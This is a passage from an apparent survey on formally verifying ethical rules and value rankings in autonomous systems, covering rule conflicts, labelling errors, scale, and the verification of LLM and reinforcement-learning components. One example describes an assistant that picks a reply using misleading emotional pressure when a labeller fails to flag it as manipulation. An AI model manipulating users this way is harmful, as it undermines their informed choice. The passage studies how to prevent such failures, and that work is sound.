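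Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) handle priorities through exceptions in *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems*. They study rules about social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural matters, which take the form "when this happens, then do that, unless something else is true". They translate the rules into abstract state machines, programs precise enough for formal analysis, and look for conflicts and redundant rules. The autonomous system can also run the resulting model while it operates. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), the conditions within a rule exclude one another, so the program always follows exactly one branch.

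Triggering a rule may always lead to a violation of another rule, or may do so only in certain situations. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls a rule "vacuously conflicting" in the first case. For example, one of the paper's rules requires a system that has adapted its behaviour to explain the change within two minutes. This rule would be vacuously conflicting if another rule forbade all explanations.

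An "unless" clause gives one consideration priority over another within a single rule. There is no general order from which a program could derive these exceptions, so designers have to settle each conflict themselves, which is the work a ranking is supposed to save. Doing this work lets them discover the conflicts before they arise in the machine's operation.

### Labels, scale and learned components

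Every proof about a ranking takes the planner's labels as given. Drechsler and Plump illustrate the risk of a wrong label with an assistant that advises a user. One reply uses misleading emotional pressure, and another presents the facts and leaves the decision to the user. With correct labels, the program prefers the second reply. If the labelling software fails to label the pressure as manipulation, the program may choose the first reply, and a proof that it follows the ranking would still be valid. The proofs also cover only the plans the planner proposes, and finding the best possible plan can be too hard for any known method.

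Scale is less of a problem for checking the comparison than for checking the system around it. The six properties in Drechsler and Plump's code allow 64 violation sets, which form 64² = 4,096 ordered pairs and 64³ = 262,144 ordered triples. A computer could quickly test all of them for contradictions and cycles. The same test on a policy with three principles, two of them at rank 5, would have shown that {5,1} and {5,5} each rank above the other under the 2013 wording. The number of cases grows when the checker also has to cover the agent's beliefs, its plans and the events around it. Dennis and colleagues left open how their 2013 method would scale, and the governor needed 1.7 million states for three tasks.

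Learned components are even harder to verify, and Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic to verify the internals of arbitrary large language models with current techniques. They suggest verifying the parts around the model, such as its calls to other software, its use of memory and certain safety-critical decisions. A ranking could then determine which of the model's proposals the system carries out, but the guarantee would depend on labels that may come from a learned component.

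If a system learns a ranking and stores it as explicit rules, the existing methods still apply. Dennis and Fisher imagine a machine that adapts its order of values to its users. It could repeat the checks against standard scenarios after each change and alert someone if the new order led to choices that most people would reject.

When a system learns its behaviour without explicit rules, one option is to verify a simplified model of that behaviour. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) presents an algorithm that checks whether a trained agent has the right obligations, and another that changes the agent's behaviour to meet them. The paper applies these algorithms to simple grid worlds and to finite models that approximate the decisions of neural networks. A proof about such a model applies to the network only where the two make the same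 decisions.
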